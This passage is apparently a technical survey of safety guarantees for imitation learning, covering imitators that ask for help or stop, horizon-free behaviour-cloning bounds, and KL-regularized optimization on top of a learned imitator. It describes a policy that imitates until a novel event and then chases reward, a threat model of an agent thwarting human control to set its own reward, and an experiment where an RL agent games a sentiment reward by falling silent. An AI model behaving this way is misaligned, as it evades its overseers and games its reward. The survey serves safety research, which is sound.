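Hubinger first objected that the paper assumes the problem away by treating the imitator as a perfect Bayesian, when in practice nobody controls what kind of model training produces. Shah pointed out that Bayes' rule here represents the training process, which selects among models that may be malign, and that the algorithm limits the damage when training selects badly. Hubinger withdrew the objection and, after reading the paper more thoroughly, said he was a lot more excited about the research.

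He kept a narrower version of it. Most of the danger, in his view, comes from the ways in which real training differs from Bayes' rule. Real training searches locally and ends with one model, whereas the guarantee needs a whole population of candidates with the true one among them. Kosoy thought that a good learning algorithm has to approximate Bayesian learning in some sense and that researchers could adapt the method. (A later section takes up how well trained networks can stand in for the list.)

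Kosoy objected that even with a perfect Bayesian, a malign hypothesis could attack through the physical side effects of running it on a computer, without making any harmful prediction. A veto on actions would not prevent this. Cohen accepted the point and described his claim as a solution in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning, which is much weaker than the post's title suggests.

### Reward-seeking learners that ask for help

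Kosoy used disagreement as a trigger for asking before Cohen and colleagues did. Her *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies a learner that seeks reward in an environment with traps, or irreversible mistakes. Suppose that sending a file would permanently end a client relationship in one possible world, and withholding it would do so in another. A learner that can't ask has to guess, and either choice ends the relationship in one of the two worlds. Earlier work avoided the problem by assuming that no traps exist or that the learner can start over.

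Her learner can instead delegate an action to an advisor. The environment must be one of finitely many possibilities, each with finitely many states. The result bounds the learner's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, and the regret goes to zero as the learner's horizon grows. Kosoy explained in the thread that the advisor must take the best action with at least some known probability and must never fall into a trap.

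Cohen asked whether the learner's chance of falling into a trap has any limit if the advisor falls into one once in a billion times. Kosoy confirmed that the published theorem gives no limit in that case, because it assumes the advisor's chance is exactly zero. She said the theorem extends easily to a small positive chance, provided that chance is far below the advisor's chance of taking the best action. Developers who don't know these probabilities can let their estimates shrink as the horizon grows. The regret still vanishes, but they get no numerical bound on it for any particular horizon.

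The stronger assumptions give a stronger result. Kosoy's learner is meant to perform nearly optimally, and the advisor doesn't, so it has to take some actions more often than she would. Cohen's imitator only has to match her, and its single parameter doesn't depend on how often she falls into each kind of trap.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) addresses the same question for online learning in general. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and points out that learning by trial and error works only if no catastrophe is possible. It therefore lets the learner ask a designated supervisor for help, and studies when this allows a formal guarantee.

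Some such conditions are unavoidable. Suppose every client's case is unlike the others, and in each case one of two possible replies does irreparable harm. A learner that can only guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten cases without harm, and asking about one case doesn't help with the next. To ask less often, it needs an assumption that lets it apply an answer from one case to another. Cohen's imitator relies on its list of candidates, and Kosoy's learner relies on its finite set of environments and states.

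### A learner that stops

All these learners need someone to answer their questions. Goel and colleagues study an imitator that works in a changed environment with nobody to ask, and stops instead. Suppose the employee works for a while at a new office the company has opened abroad. The developers have clients' messages and her replies from home, but only the messages from abroad, perhaps because her replies there went through another system. The assistant should rarely stop at home, and abroad it should do about as well as she would until it stops.

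If the employee is predictable, the algorithm keeps every policy in its class that reproduces all her recorded replies. One of these becomes the assistant's policy, and a few others serve as validators. The assistant works until a validator would have acted differently, then stops permanently.

A few validators are enough because of a symmetry. If $K$ validators and one challenger are drawn independently from the same distribution over the surviving policies, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the assistant before any validator does is at most $1/(K+1)$. A standard result about two-player games then implies that there is a way of drawing validators that works about equally well against every surviving policy. The employee's own policy is one of them, so the validators usually stop the assistant no later than she would have departed from it. With 99 validators, the exceptions make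 up about 1% of the recorded trajectories from abroad. The number of validators doesn't depend on the horizon or on how many policies there are.

With $n$ trajectories from each place, the stopping rate at home and the excess cost abroad, measured as a share of the largest possible cost, both shrink like $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. For half a billion policies and 95% confidence, the full formula requires about 5.6 million trajectories from each place to keep the stopping rate to 1% and the excess cost to 3.5%.

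If the only harm is a leak of the client list, the 3.5% adds to the employee's own chance of a leak, as in a total variation bound. Unlike the ordinary guarantees for cloning, this one also holds abroad.

When the employee acts at random, the assistant relies on the running total of small differences mentioned in the first section, here a sum of squared Hellinger distances between its action probabilities and a validator's. It then needs much more data. To bring both errors down to $\varepsilon$ with a predictable employee, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ recorded trajectories with her replies. Goel and colleagues prove that with a random employee some problems require $1/\varepsilon^3$ even with a single step, and their method may need $1/\varepsilon^5$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are ten thousand, a million and ten billion trajectories, leaving out other factors. They also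 know of no efficient way to compute the validators for a random employee.

### When no candidate is right

Unlike Cohen's imitator, this one has a version for predictable employees whose policy is not in the class. A policy's error is the larger of its chances, at home and abroad, of departing from the employee at some point in a trajectory. $\Delta$ is the smallest error of any policy in the class, and it measures how far the class falls short.

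No policy may now fit all her recorded replies, so the algorithm starts from the one that departs from her in the fewest trajectories. Validators may disagree with her records too, at a penalty. With unlimited data, $K$ validators and the penalty also set to $K$, both the stopping rate at home and the excess cost abroad are at most

$$(K+1)\Delta+\frac1K.$$

More validators catch more of the assistant's mistakes, but each one also adds needless stops. The best number of validators is $K\approx1/\sqrt\Delta$, which gives a bound of about $2\sqrt\Delta$. If the best policy departs from the employee in 1% of trajectories, the bound is 21%. A 2% bound requires a policy that departs in only one trajectory in 10,000. The bound holds on average over the random choice of validators, so an unlucky draw can do worse.

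The same bound applies when one person supplied the recordings made at home and another supplied those made abroad, provided some policy in the class is close to both.

Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander. The training data came from calm conditions, and the test added wind and a stronger initial push. They used 30 trajectories from each setting and chose three validators by a shortcut, because the exact method required too much computation. Over 20 trials, with a suitable threshold, the lander ran almost without interruption in calm conditions and often handed over in the wind. The results support using disagreement as a warning sign, but not the numbers in the theorems, since the shortcut isn't the algorithm the researchers analyze.

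### Who pays

Asking takes the demonstrator's time, and she has to be available when the question comes. She can read a client's history before she answers an e-mail, but a car in traffic may need her answer within a second. The selective imitator doesn't need her to be available, but its developers must have recordings of her working in the new environment, so she spends the time in advance. When it stops, the clients bear the consequences of any work left undone.

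The basic guarantee for stopping leaves out those costs because it covers only what happens before the stop. An assistant could promise a client an urgent repair, stop, and still score as well as the employee did up to that moment. Goel and colleagues prove another version in which the employee takes over at the stopping point and the costs are counted to the end. Up to the allowed error, this rules out an assistant that leaves her with a situation she can't repair. But it applies only if she is there to take over, which brings back the availability problem.

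The theorem also does not limit how often the assistant stops abroad unless the new environment is close to the old one in total variation. In a very different country, the assistant could stop at the first message every time and still satisfy the guarantee. Unlike Cohen's imitator, it gets no answer to learn from when it stops, so it will stop again for the next client with the same problem.

Disagreement can also come at a bad time. In their example, a car trained on dry roads meets a blizzard and pulls over, which is safe if there is room. A malign candidate that can't make the car crash might still disagree with the others while the car is in the middle of a junction. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking never makes a safe situation unsafe, and she noted that people should question this. Christiano worried that many cautious systems could meet the same unfamiliar situation and all wait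 for a human at once.

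## 2024: guarantees for ordinary behavior cloning over whole trajectories

Even if a company can't ask an employee questions and lacks recordings of her from every new market, it will usually have her sent mail, and it will train on that mail with log loss. The standard guarantee for this procedure multiplied the error per reply by the horizon, so it seemed too weak to be useful for long jobs. Foster and colleagues removed that factor by analyzing whole trajectories instead of single replies.

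### Log loss fits the whole trajectory

The probability of the entire archive under a candidate policy is the product of the probabilities the candidate gives to all the recorded replies and the probabilities of the clients' messages. The clients' probabilities are the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the lowest total log loss also makes the archive most probable. Choosing that candidate is maximum-likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method. Cloning with log loss therefore estimates the distribution over whole trajectories, even though it trains on one reply at a time.

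Suppose the learner chooses among $N$ policies, one of which is exactly the employee's, and has $n$ independent trajectories. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(P,Q)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear in the bound. Suppose a wrong candidate's trajectory distribution $Q'$ is at squared distance $D^2$ from $P$. For a trajectory $\tau$ written by the employee, $\sqrt{Q'(\tau)/P(\tau)}$ is $1-\tfrac12D^2$ on average. The trajectories are independent, so the product of these square roots over all $n$ trajectories has average $(1-\tfrac12D^2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. The wrong candidate fits the archive at least as well as the true policy only if this product is 1 or more, and a nonnegative quantity reaches 1 with probability no greater than its average. The chance that any candidate at that distance or farther fits at least as well as the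 true policy is therefore at most $Ne^{-nD^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the bound.

A trajectory counts as one observation, however many replies it contains. If each trajectory is a year of mail, ten years of mail give $n=10$.

The bound uses the Hellinger distance because no similar bound on KL is available. If the employee does something only once in $10n$ trajectories, the archive will probably contain no example of it, and a candidate that gives it probability zero can still be selected. That candidate's forward KL is infinite, but its squared Hellinger distance is only about $1/(10n)$. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) bounded the KL between trajectory distributions for cloning in problems with finitely many states. Foster and colleagues say this bound grows linearly with the horizon and needs a minimum probability for every action, and they expect both limitations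 to be inherent to KL. For a catastrophe the employee avoids, though, a Hellinger bound is about as good as one on forward KL.

### Disagreement is the same whoever writes

Now suppose the employee never chooses at random. She answers all the mail, and for each message the assistant drafts a reply that nobody sends. Let $\rho$ be the chance that at least one draft in a trajectory differs from what she sent. If they swap roles, so that the assistant writes to the clients and she drafts, $\rho$ stays the same. The probability that they agree all the way through is

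$$1-\rho=\sum_{\tau}\prod_{t=1}^{H}\mu(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)\,\pi^D(a_t\mid h_t)\,\pi^I(a_t\mid h_t),$$

and exchanging $\pi^D$ and $\pi^I$ doesn't change it.

The older analysis measured the assistant's errors on the employee's histories and paid a factor of $H$ to draw conclusions about the assistant's own histories. Symmetry makes that step free. If the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and $R$, the assistant loses at most $R\rho$ compared with her. And $\rho$ is at most the squared Hellinger distance, because every trajectory on which the assistant departs from a predictable employee is one she would never produce, and those trajectories alone contribute $\rho$ to the sum. Foster and colleagues use a looser constant in this step and conclude that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

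$$V(\pi^D)-V(\pi^I)\;\le\;\frac{8R\log(2N/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the horizon is 1,000 and the logarithm equals 10, keeping the loss to 1% of $R$ takes 8,000 trajectories. The older formula, without its constants, gives one million.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound of 2010, which covers every learner with a given average error rate, including one that makes one mistake in every trajectory. An assistant that reproduces $n$ recorded trajectories without a mistake is unlikely to be such a learner. Foster and colleagues show that counting errors also gives a horizon-free bound if all candidates are predictable, one of them is the employee's policy, and training finds a candidate with no errors.

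When training is imperfect, the guarantee for error counting depends on the horizon again, since an average error rate of $\varepsilon$ above the minimum can reduce total reward by on the order of $RH\varepsilon$. With log loss, falling short of the best fit by $\varepsilon$ nats adds only on the order of $R\varepsilon$ to the bound. This comparison overstates the advantage of log loss, because the nats are counted over the whole trajectory. An assistant that is 0.001 nats short on each reply is 10 nats short over a year of 10,000 replies, and the bound guarantees nothing at that point.

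$N$ can also depend on the horizon. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, the number of policies is the product of the numbers of rules at each step, so $\log N$ grows in proportion to $H$. With a reward at every step, the loss is then quadratic in $H$ again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, the earlier result for small state spaces, covers this setting, since the learner may need a different action for each state at each step. Its quadratic lower bound therefore still holds. The same paper shows that a learner that knows exactly how the environment responds can reduce the dependence on the horizon by a factor of at least $\sqrt H$. For mail, this would require an exact model of the clients.

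Most practical systems use the same parameters at every step. For deterministic tabular policies of this kind, $\log N$ is $|\mathcal S|\log|\mathcal A|$, regardless of the horizon. For policies defined by $d$ weights on fixed features, the squared distance is of order $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor that depends on $H$.

### When the demonstrator chooses at random

The quantity $\rho$ is useless for an employee who flips a coin before offering a phone call, because even a perfect copy of her would flip its own coin and often disagree. The Hellinger bound still holds, but turning it into a bound on reward is harder. Up to constants, the result is

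$$V(\pi^D)-V(\pi^I)\;\lesssim\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}+R\log n\cdot\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the employee's random choices affect her reward. At each step, choosing a reply changes the future reward she can expect, and $\sigma^2$ is the square of that change, averaged over her trajectories and summed over the steps. A predictable employee has $\sigma=0$, and so does one who only randomizes between equally good replies. This sum never exceeds the variance of her total reward, so it doesn't add a factor of $H$ when $R$ is fixed.

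The main difficulty in the proof is that these differences cancel on average only when the employee writes. Their running total rarely gets much larger than $R$ when she writes, but it might when the assistant does. Foster and colleagues stop the sum when it gets too large and assume a loss of the full $R$ on those trajectories. Since the total seldom gets that large when the employee writes and the two distributions are close, it seldom does when the assistant writes either.

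When there is a reward at every step, so that $R=H$, any learner needs on the order of $H^2$ trajectories with some stochastic demonstrators, but only on the order of $H$ are needed with a deterministic one. On the order of $H$ trajectories are also enough with a stochastic demonstrator if no single choice can change the expected future reward by more than a constant.

### The limit for every learner

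The $1/n$ rate for predictable demonstrators is the best possible in general. Foster and colleagues prove this with an example that has two kinds of clients, a common one and a rare one that appears in a trajectory with probability $1/(56n)$. Two candidate policies treat common clients identically but act differently at every step with rare ones. The chance that $n$ demonstrations include a rare client is below 2%. A learner that has seen none can't tell which policy the employee follows, and for at least one of the two it loses on the order of $H/n$ on average.

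Asking doesn't get around this, because the learner can only ask about clients who turn up. Counting only the episodes in which it asks doesn't help either. In another construction there are $m$ equally common kinds of clients, and the employee may treat one kind differently from the rest. To find out which, a learner has to ask questions in on the order of $m$ episodes. For random demonstrators the lower bound is of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and it also applies to learners that ask.

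So no querying method beats cloning on every class of policies, but on some classes the advantage is large:

- **Separate rules and repairable mistakes.** If each step has its own rule, a log-loss version of DAgger replaces $R$ in the bound for a predictable demonstrator with $u$, the most that one mistake can cost if she takes over right after it.
- **Cheap answers.** Foster and colleagues count a fully annotated trajectory as one unit. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts the cost per annotated state instead, and proves that a version of DAgger that asks for one answer per round beats cloning when mistakes are cheap to repair.
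- **Complicated habits with a simple repair.** Suppose the employee picks at random among 500 greetings out of a possible thousand, and one standard follow-up makes up for a wrong greeting. Cloning has to learn the 500 greetings, but a learner that asks can use any greeting and learn the follow-up. It earns what she earns, although its distribution over greetings is nothing like hers.
- **Revealing situations.** In another construction, the employee would give away her whole policy in a situation she never enters. A learner that goes there on purpose identifies the policy in a few episodes, but it has to do something she would never do.

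*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* considers an employee who makes slips. At each step, with probability $\eta$, she does something other than what she intends, and the learner should match her intentions. If the learner has only recordings, the number of trajectories it needs grows exponentially with the horizon $H$. At $\eta=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, only about one recording in 23,000 is free of slips. If the learner can ask her what she would do in histories it produced itself, on the order of $H^2\log N/(\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2)$ rounds are enough for a loss of $\varepsilon$, even though her answers contain slips too. That result assumes the learner knows how often she slips and in what way. The difference between matching her intentions and matching her recordings matters for safety because an assistant that matches the recorded distribution perfectly also copies her accidental leaks,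 at the same rate.

### What the experiments measured

Foster and colleagues tested how the horizon affects cloning on four tasks. In each, a neural network served as the demonstrator, and an imitator with the same architecture started from random weights. They scaled the rewards so that the range stayed the same as the horizon changed.

On Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, the imitator's shortfall in reward hardly changed as the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps. The shortfall fell slightly on the Atari game BeamRider, possibly because longer trajectories contain more data, and rose slightly in a simple driving game.

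The language task was to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order. The imitator, a small language model, scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The shortfall clearly grew with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer strings need a more complicated policy and hence a larger policy class. As evidence, they found that a measure of the demonstrator network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also grew with length. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a "horizon-free" guarantee doesn't prevent the shortfall from growing with length when longer tasks are also harder.

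They draw a similar lesson for language models. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that errors must accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If the reward is a single score for a right or wrong answer, the theorem's bound does not explicitly depend on the length of the text. Any accumulation must then come from how well the model has learned the distribution.

The Walker2d experiment supports the theorem less directly than it seems to. Its actions are continuous. The demonstrator always took the action at the center of its network's distribution, while the imitator's distribution had some spread. Two such policies disagree at every step as measured by $\rho$, no matter how similar their walking looks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds for problems with continuous actions that hold even if the demonstrations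 are infinitely long, so longer recordings need not make cloning easier.

All four experiments measured average reward over a limited number of runs, so none could have detected a failure that happens once in a million trajectories.

### How many demonstrations a rare leak requires

For the mail assistant, let a trajectory be one exchange with a client, with four replies on average. The employee then completes 2,500 exchanges a year. Suppose $\log(N/\delta)=1000$, which is modest, since 45 parameters of 32 bits each can already encode about that many policies. The event inequality for the squared Hellinger distance implies that if the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the assistant's chance of a leak satisfies

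$$q\;\le\;\big(\sqrt p+\sqrt\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

The table assumes an employee who would never leak the list, so $p=0$.

| Recorded exchanges | Her working time | Squared Hellinger distance at most | Leaks the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 0.2 | 500 a year |
| 1 million | 400 years | 0.002 | 5 a year |
| 2 billion | 800,000 years | $10^{-6}$ | one in 400 years |
| 2 trillion | 800 million years | $10^{-9}$ | one in 400,000 years |

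Reducing $\delta$ from 5% to one in a billion adds only about 18 to the logarithm, so the obstacle is the $n$ in the denominator.

The variance term doesn't help either. If the reward is 1 for an exchange without a leak and 0 otherwise, and the employee leaks with probability $10^{-9}$, then $\sigma^2$ is at most $10^{-9}$. With a million exchanges, the term containing $\sigma$ is about $10^{-6}$, but the other term is still at least 0.001, however rarely she leaks.

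A cleverer proof would not remove this limit. Suppose she offers a phone call in exactly half of her exchanges, while a rival candidate offers one in 50.05% and also leaks the list once in ten million exchanges. Over a million recorded exchanges without a leak, the rival's leaking lowers its log-likelihood by only 0.1 nats. If the share of calls in the archive exceeds about 50.03% by chance, the rival fits better than the true distribution, and minimizing log loss selects it. This happens in about 27% of archives. If the rival leaked once in 100,000 exchanges, its log-likelihood would fall by 10 nats and it would almost never win. Maximum likelihood can therefore eliminate a leak that is much more common than $1/n$, but a candidate with a rarer leak can still be selected if it happens to fit the rest of the data better.

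The archive is also likely to miss rare situations. If one exchange in 56 million begins with a request that only the employee knows to refuse, a million recordings will almost certainly not contain it. The construction with two kinds of clients then applies directly, and the leak is the lost reward. Without an assumption that connects this request to others, no learner can infer what she would do.

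Several assumptions would be enough to prevent a leak. If no candidate in the class ever leaks, the assistant can't either. If the class links the rare request to common ones, so that a policy that refuses one kind must refuse the other, the assistant can learn the right answer from ordinary mail. The Bayesian imitator's veto is another safeguard, but it works only when the employee is available.

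Developers can also change where the demonstrations come from. Suppose a leak is possible only when a client asks for references, which happens in one exchange out of a million. Developers could stage a million such requests, record her answers, and train on these together with a million ordinary exchanges. The bound of 0.002 then applies to the staged requests. Multiplying it by how often real clients ask for references limits leaks to two in a billion exchanges, or one every 200,000 years. This works only if she answers staged requests as she would real ones, and if someone has correctly listed the situations in which a leak can happen.

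## Since 2024: optimizing a reward on top of a learned imitator

The earlier section applied quantilizers and KL budgets to a perfect copy of the employee, but an assistant cloned from her recorded mail is an imperfect copy. With a million recorded exchanges, the bound for ordinary cloning allows the assistant to leak the client list in one exchange out of 500, even if she never would. Suppose the assistant does leak that often, and the company now optimizes it to attract more replies from clients while limiting its KL divergence from the original assistant. Making the leak certain then requires a divergence of log 500, or 6.2 nats. If the company could instead measure the divergence from an employee who leaks in one exchange out of a billion, the same change would require 20.7 nats. A quantilizer with $f=0.01$ can make the leak a hundred times as likely as it is under the original assistant,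 which raises its probability to 20%.

Cohen and colleagues made this gap the subject of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which they first circulated in 2024.

### The missing triangle inequality

The employee follows policy $\pi^D$, the learned assistant follows $\pi^I$ and the optimized program follows $\pi$. Training on the archive lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^D\parallel\pi^I)$, and the constraint during optimization limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi^I)$. Safety depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi^D)$, which neither step controls directly.

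The first two don't limit the third, because KL has no triangle inequality. In the earlier example, if the assistant sometimes leaks the list and the employee never does, a program that copies the assistant exactly has zero KL from the assistant but infinite KL from the employee.

Such a program only repeats the assistant's own error, but with a budget it can make that error more likely. If the assistant leaks with probability 0.005, a budget of 5.3 nats is enough to make the leak certain.

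Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns situations in which the assistant's chance of a leak doesn't shrink as the archive grows.

### A program that waits for something new

The theorem is about an idealized imitator, $\xi$, that uses Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It is a Bayesian learner whose candidates are all the programs that predict the next action. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, and $\xi$ predicts with the weighted average of all candidates.

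Let $E$ be an event that has never happened so far, such as a message dated 2030 when the archive ends in 2029. Let $U$ be the utility that the optimizer maximizes, a number between 0 and 1 for each course of events, and let $K(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. When $E$ happens for the first time, after a history $h$, then for any value $v$ below the highest achievable one there is a policy $\pi$ that expects more than $v$ and satisfies

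$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\xi)\;<\;\Delta\log 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d.$$

The constant $d$ covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. It doesn't depend on the event, the date or the horizon. (The published statement divides by $\log 2$ where the proof multiplies, which makes the stated limit about twice as large as it needs to be.)

The proof builds the policy out of the imitator's own candidates:

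1. Take any program $s$ that predicts the employee. Write a second program $s'$ that runs $s$ until $E$ happens and from then on looks for the actions with the highest expected utility and takes them.
2. The extra code is at most $\Delta$ bits long, so $s'$ starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $s$.
3. Until $E$ happens, $s$ and $s'$ make identical predictions. No amount of mail can change the ratio of their weights.
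4. Every candidate has such a twin. When $E$ happens, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking behavior.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeker gives it. The log of the ratio is at most $\Delta\log2$ on every sequence, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

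These twins resemble the malign hypotheses of the earlier debate, but they need not be malign. Each is a guess about the employee, for example that she answers mail normally until 2030 and then does whatever brings in the most replies. No letter she wrote before 2030 rules this out.

The third term in $\Delta$ accounts for the target that determines when the search stops. The program contains this target, which is the value $v$ multiplied by the probability of everything observed so far. Since $v$ can be chosen freely, a rounded target is enough. If that probability is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, writing down the exponent takes 30 bits, and specifying the target to within 1% takes about seven more, plus some overhead.

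Suppose $\Delta$ is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes of code. Without optimization, the imitator would behave like the reward-seeker with a negligible probability of about $2^{-1000}$. An optimizer can make that behavior certain by using 693 nats. That is much more than the budgets considered so far, but developers often set budgets in nats per token. If a year of mail consists of 10,000 replies of 200 tokens each, an allowance of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 2,000 nats. Even with a total budget of 10 nats, the optimizer can switch to the reward-seeker's behavior in about 1.4% of cases and copy the imitator in the rest.

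Step 5 limits the likelihood ratio as well as the KL divergence, so a cap on the ratio excludes this policy only if the cap is below $2^\Delta$. A cap of 100 excludes it unless the switch takes fewer than seven bits. The weakness of an ordinary quantilizer on top of a learned imitator is that it multiplies the probability of errors that are already fairly common, as in the 20% example.

Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the high-reward policy is harmful. In the case that worries them, the agent can get maximal reward permanently only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward, and it is capable enough to recognize this. If harmless behavior already earned nearly the maximum, the theorem would only imply that the optimizer could behave harmlessly while staying close to the imitator. The assumption is easy to accept for an assistant rewarded for the number of replies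 it gets, since it could provoke a client into writing back in many ways.

### Why more data hardly helps

As the archive grows, the imitator gets better at everyday predictions, and events that used to be new become familiar. Once the demonstrator has answered mail dated 2030, the twins that match her only until 2030 lose their weight. The optimizer then has to wait for another new event, and the safe budget depends on the complexity of the simplest one remaining.

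Proposition 2 in the paper states that this complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses a simple event, the arrival of step $T$. Each step is unprecedented when it arrives, and describing the event takes about as many bits as describing the number $T$. Some large numbers, such as powers of two, have very short descriptions. After a million steps, the next power of two is $2^{20}$, and after a trillion it is $2^{40}$. The exponent 20 takes five bits to write and 40 takes six, so making the archive a million times longer adds one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the complexity of waiting for the next power of two.

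The proposition doesn't establish when the simple event will occur. An assistant that has taken a trillion steps and takes two million more each year would reach step $2^{40}$ in about fifty thousand years. Events such as a new calendar year or the first client from a new country are more relevant in practice. For these, Cohen and colleagues rely on an analogy to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still constantly encounter unprecedented road conditions. They conclude that developers should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation when they want a base policy for restraining an optimizer.

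### The silent teacher

Solomonoff induction can't be computed, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, using the base model, which was trained only to predict text. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. A small network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score served as the teacher's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

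The usual method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each nat of divergence from the base model. In the experiments, the agent ignored this penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and when the penalty was larger, the agent never learned anything. The experiments therefore switched to a hard divergence budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network chose what fraction of the remaining budget to use. The budget rose from zero to its final value, 10 or 20 nats, over the first half of training.

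With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which made the student fall silent too. An empty reply is scored as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Since rewards add up over the episode, many empty exchanges give a higher total than a few pleasant ones, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. It used most of the 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent could not switch spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats to move toward that behavior, with moderate success.

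GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

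The margins are 95% confidence intervals and correspond to about 300 pairs per comparison, but there were only three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others. This is defensible, since the claim concerns well-optimized agents, but one of the four agents at the tighter budget did not learn the trick.

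They also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halves the average divergence per token. The share of silent replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of each conversation came after the switch.

Cohen and colleagues note that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They therefore guess that the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, although it is within 10 nats of the model trained on that text. The guess is reasonable for a teacher who is always silent but weaker for the 10-nat agent, which was silent only part of the time. Nobody measured the agent's distance from real conversations.

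Their argument for the theorem has four steps, and the experiment is consistent with three of them: that an imitator gives real weight to things its demonstrators wouldn't do, that an optimizer can amplify this weight, and that the imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behavior. It doesn't test the fourth, that near-optimal policies are simple in general. Silence is simple, and it is probably the best policy for this reward, but it isn't simple *because* it is the best. The setup also contained no unprecedented event for the agent to wait for, and the agent instead created a new situation itself by falling silent.

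### Regularizing to the pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the base policy. They replace the weighted average with the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), which gives each action the smallest probability $m(a)$ that any candidate in its top set gives it. While the true policy is in the top set, $m(a)\le\pi^D(a)$ for every action. Then $\log(\pi/m)$ is never smaller than $\log(\pi/\pi^D)$, and averaging over what the optimizer does gives

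$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel m)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi^D).$$

The pessimistic imitator $m$ lies below the employee's probabilities everywhere, so any program within 10 nats of $m$ is also within 10 nats of the employee. A twin that waits until 2030 and then chases replies can now lower the probability of other actions but can't raise the probability of its own.

According to Cohen and colleagues, an agent with an ordinary Bayesian imitator avoids only the actions it knows the demonstrator would never take, while an agent with the pessimistic imitator also avoids actions the demonstrator might never take.

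The repair restores only the guarantee that holds for a perfect imitator. If the employee would never leak the list, the optimized program never leaks it. If she would leak it with probability one in a billion, a budget of 10 nats still allows the program to leak it with probability 52%, as it did when the imitator was perfect.

The probabilities $m(a)$ add up to $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the chance that the imitator would ask for help, so a program that must always act diverges from $m$ by at least $-\log(1-\theta)$ nats per reply. In the earlier phone-call example, where $\theta$ was 0.1, that is 0.105 nats, so a budget of 10 nats would run out after 95 replies even if the program tried only to copy the employee. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act. They suggest giving an interrupted course of events zero utility, so that the optimizer acts whenever its budget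 allows, and having the employee take over when it doesn't act.

It is hard to say how often the program would decline, but the twins make it decline more often. The parameter $\alpha$, which sets the size of the top set, has to be smaller than the starting weight of the employee's true model. If describing her takes ten million bits, $\alpha$ is below $2^{-10{,}000{,}000}$. Once her true model has most of the weight, its twins with a thousand bits of extra code easily qualify for the top set. At each simple new event, some of them will predict her wrongly, and the program will have to ask. The answer will usually remove the twins it contradicts, but others will be wrong about other events.

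No tractable version exists. Cohen and colleagues think that an ensemble of separately trained models might be a step toward one, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. They also accept that staying close to human behavior limits what a superhuman system can achieve.

### Replies and other repairs

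When the paper by Cohen and colleagues appeared on the online forum LessWrong, readers first raised that limit. One wrote that the plan works until you want the AI to do something you couldn't do yourself, and that a superhuman system needs a more direct definition of good and bad. Another answered that if you can predict future rewards from past ones, you can probably also use past behavior to predict what is normal in a new situation, so imitation needn't be more limited than reward. The reply was that rewards can cover more, since you can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if you would never have taken the steps that led to it. That seems right about ability, but it doesn't resolve the safety question, because the flawed reward was the reason for the constraint.

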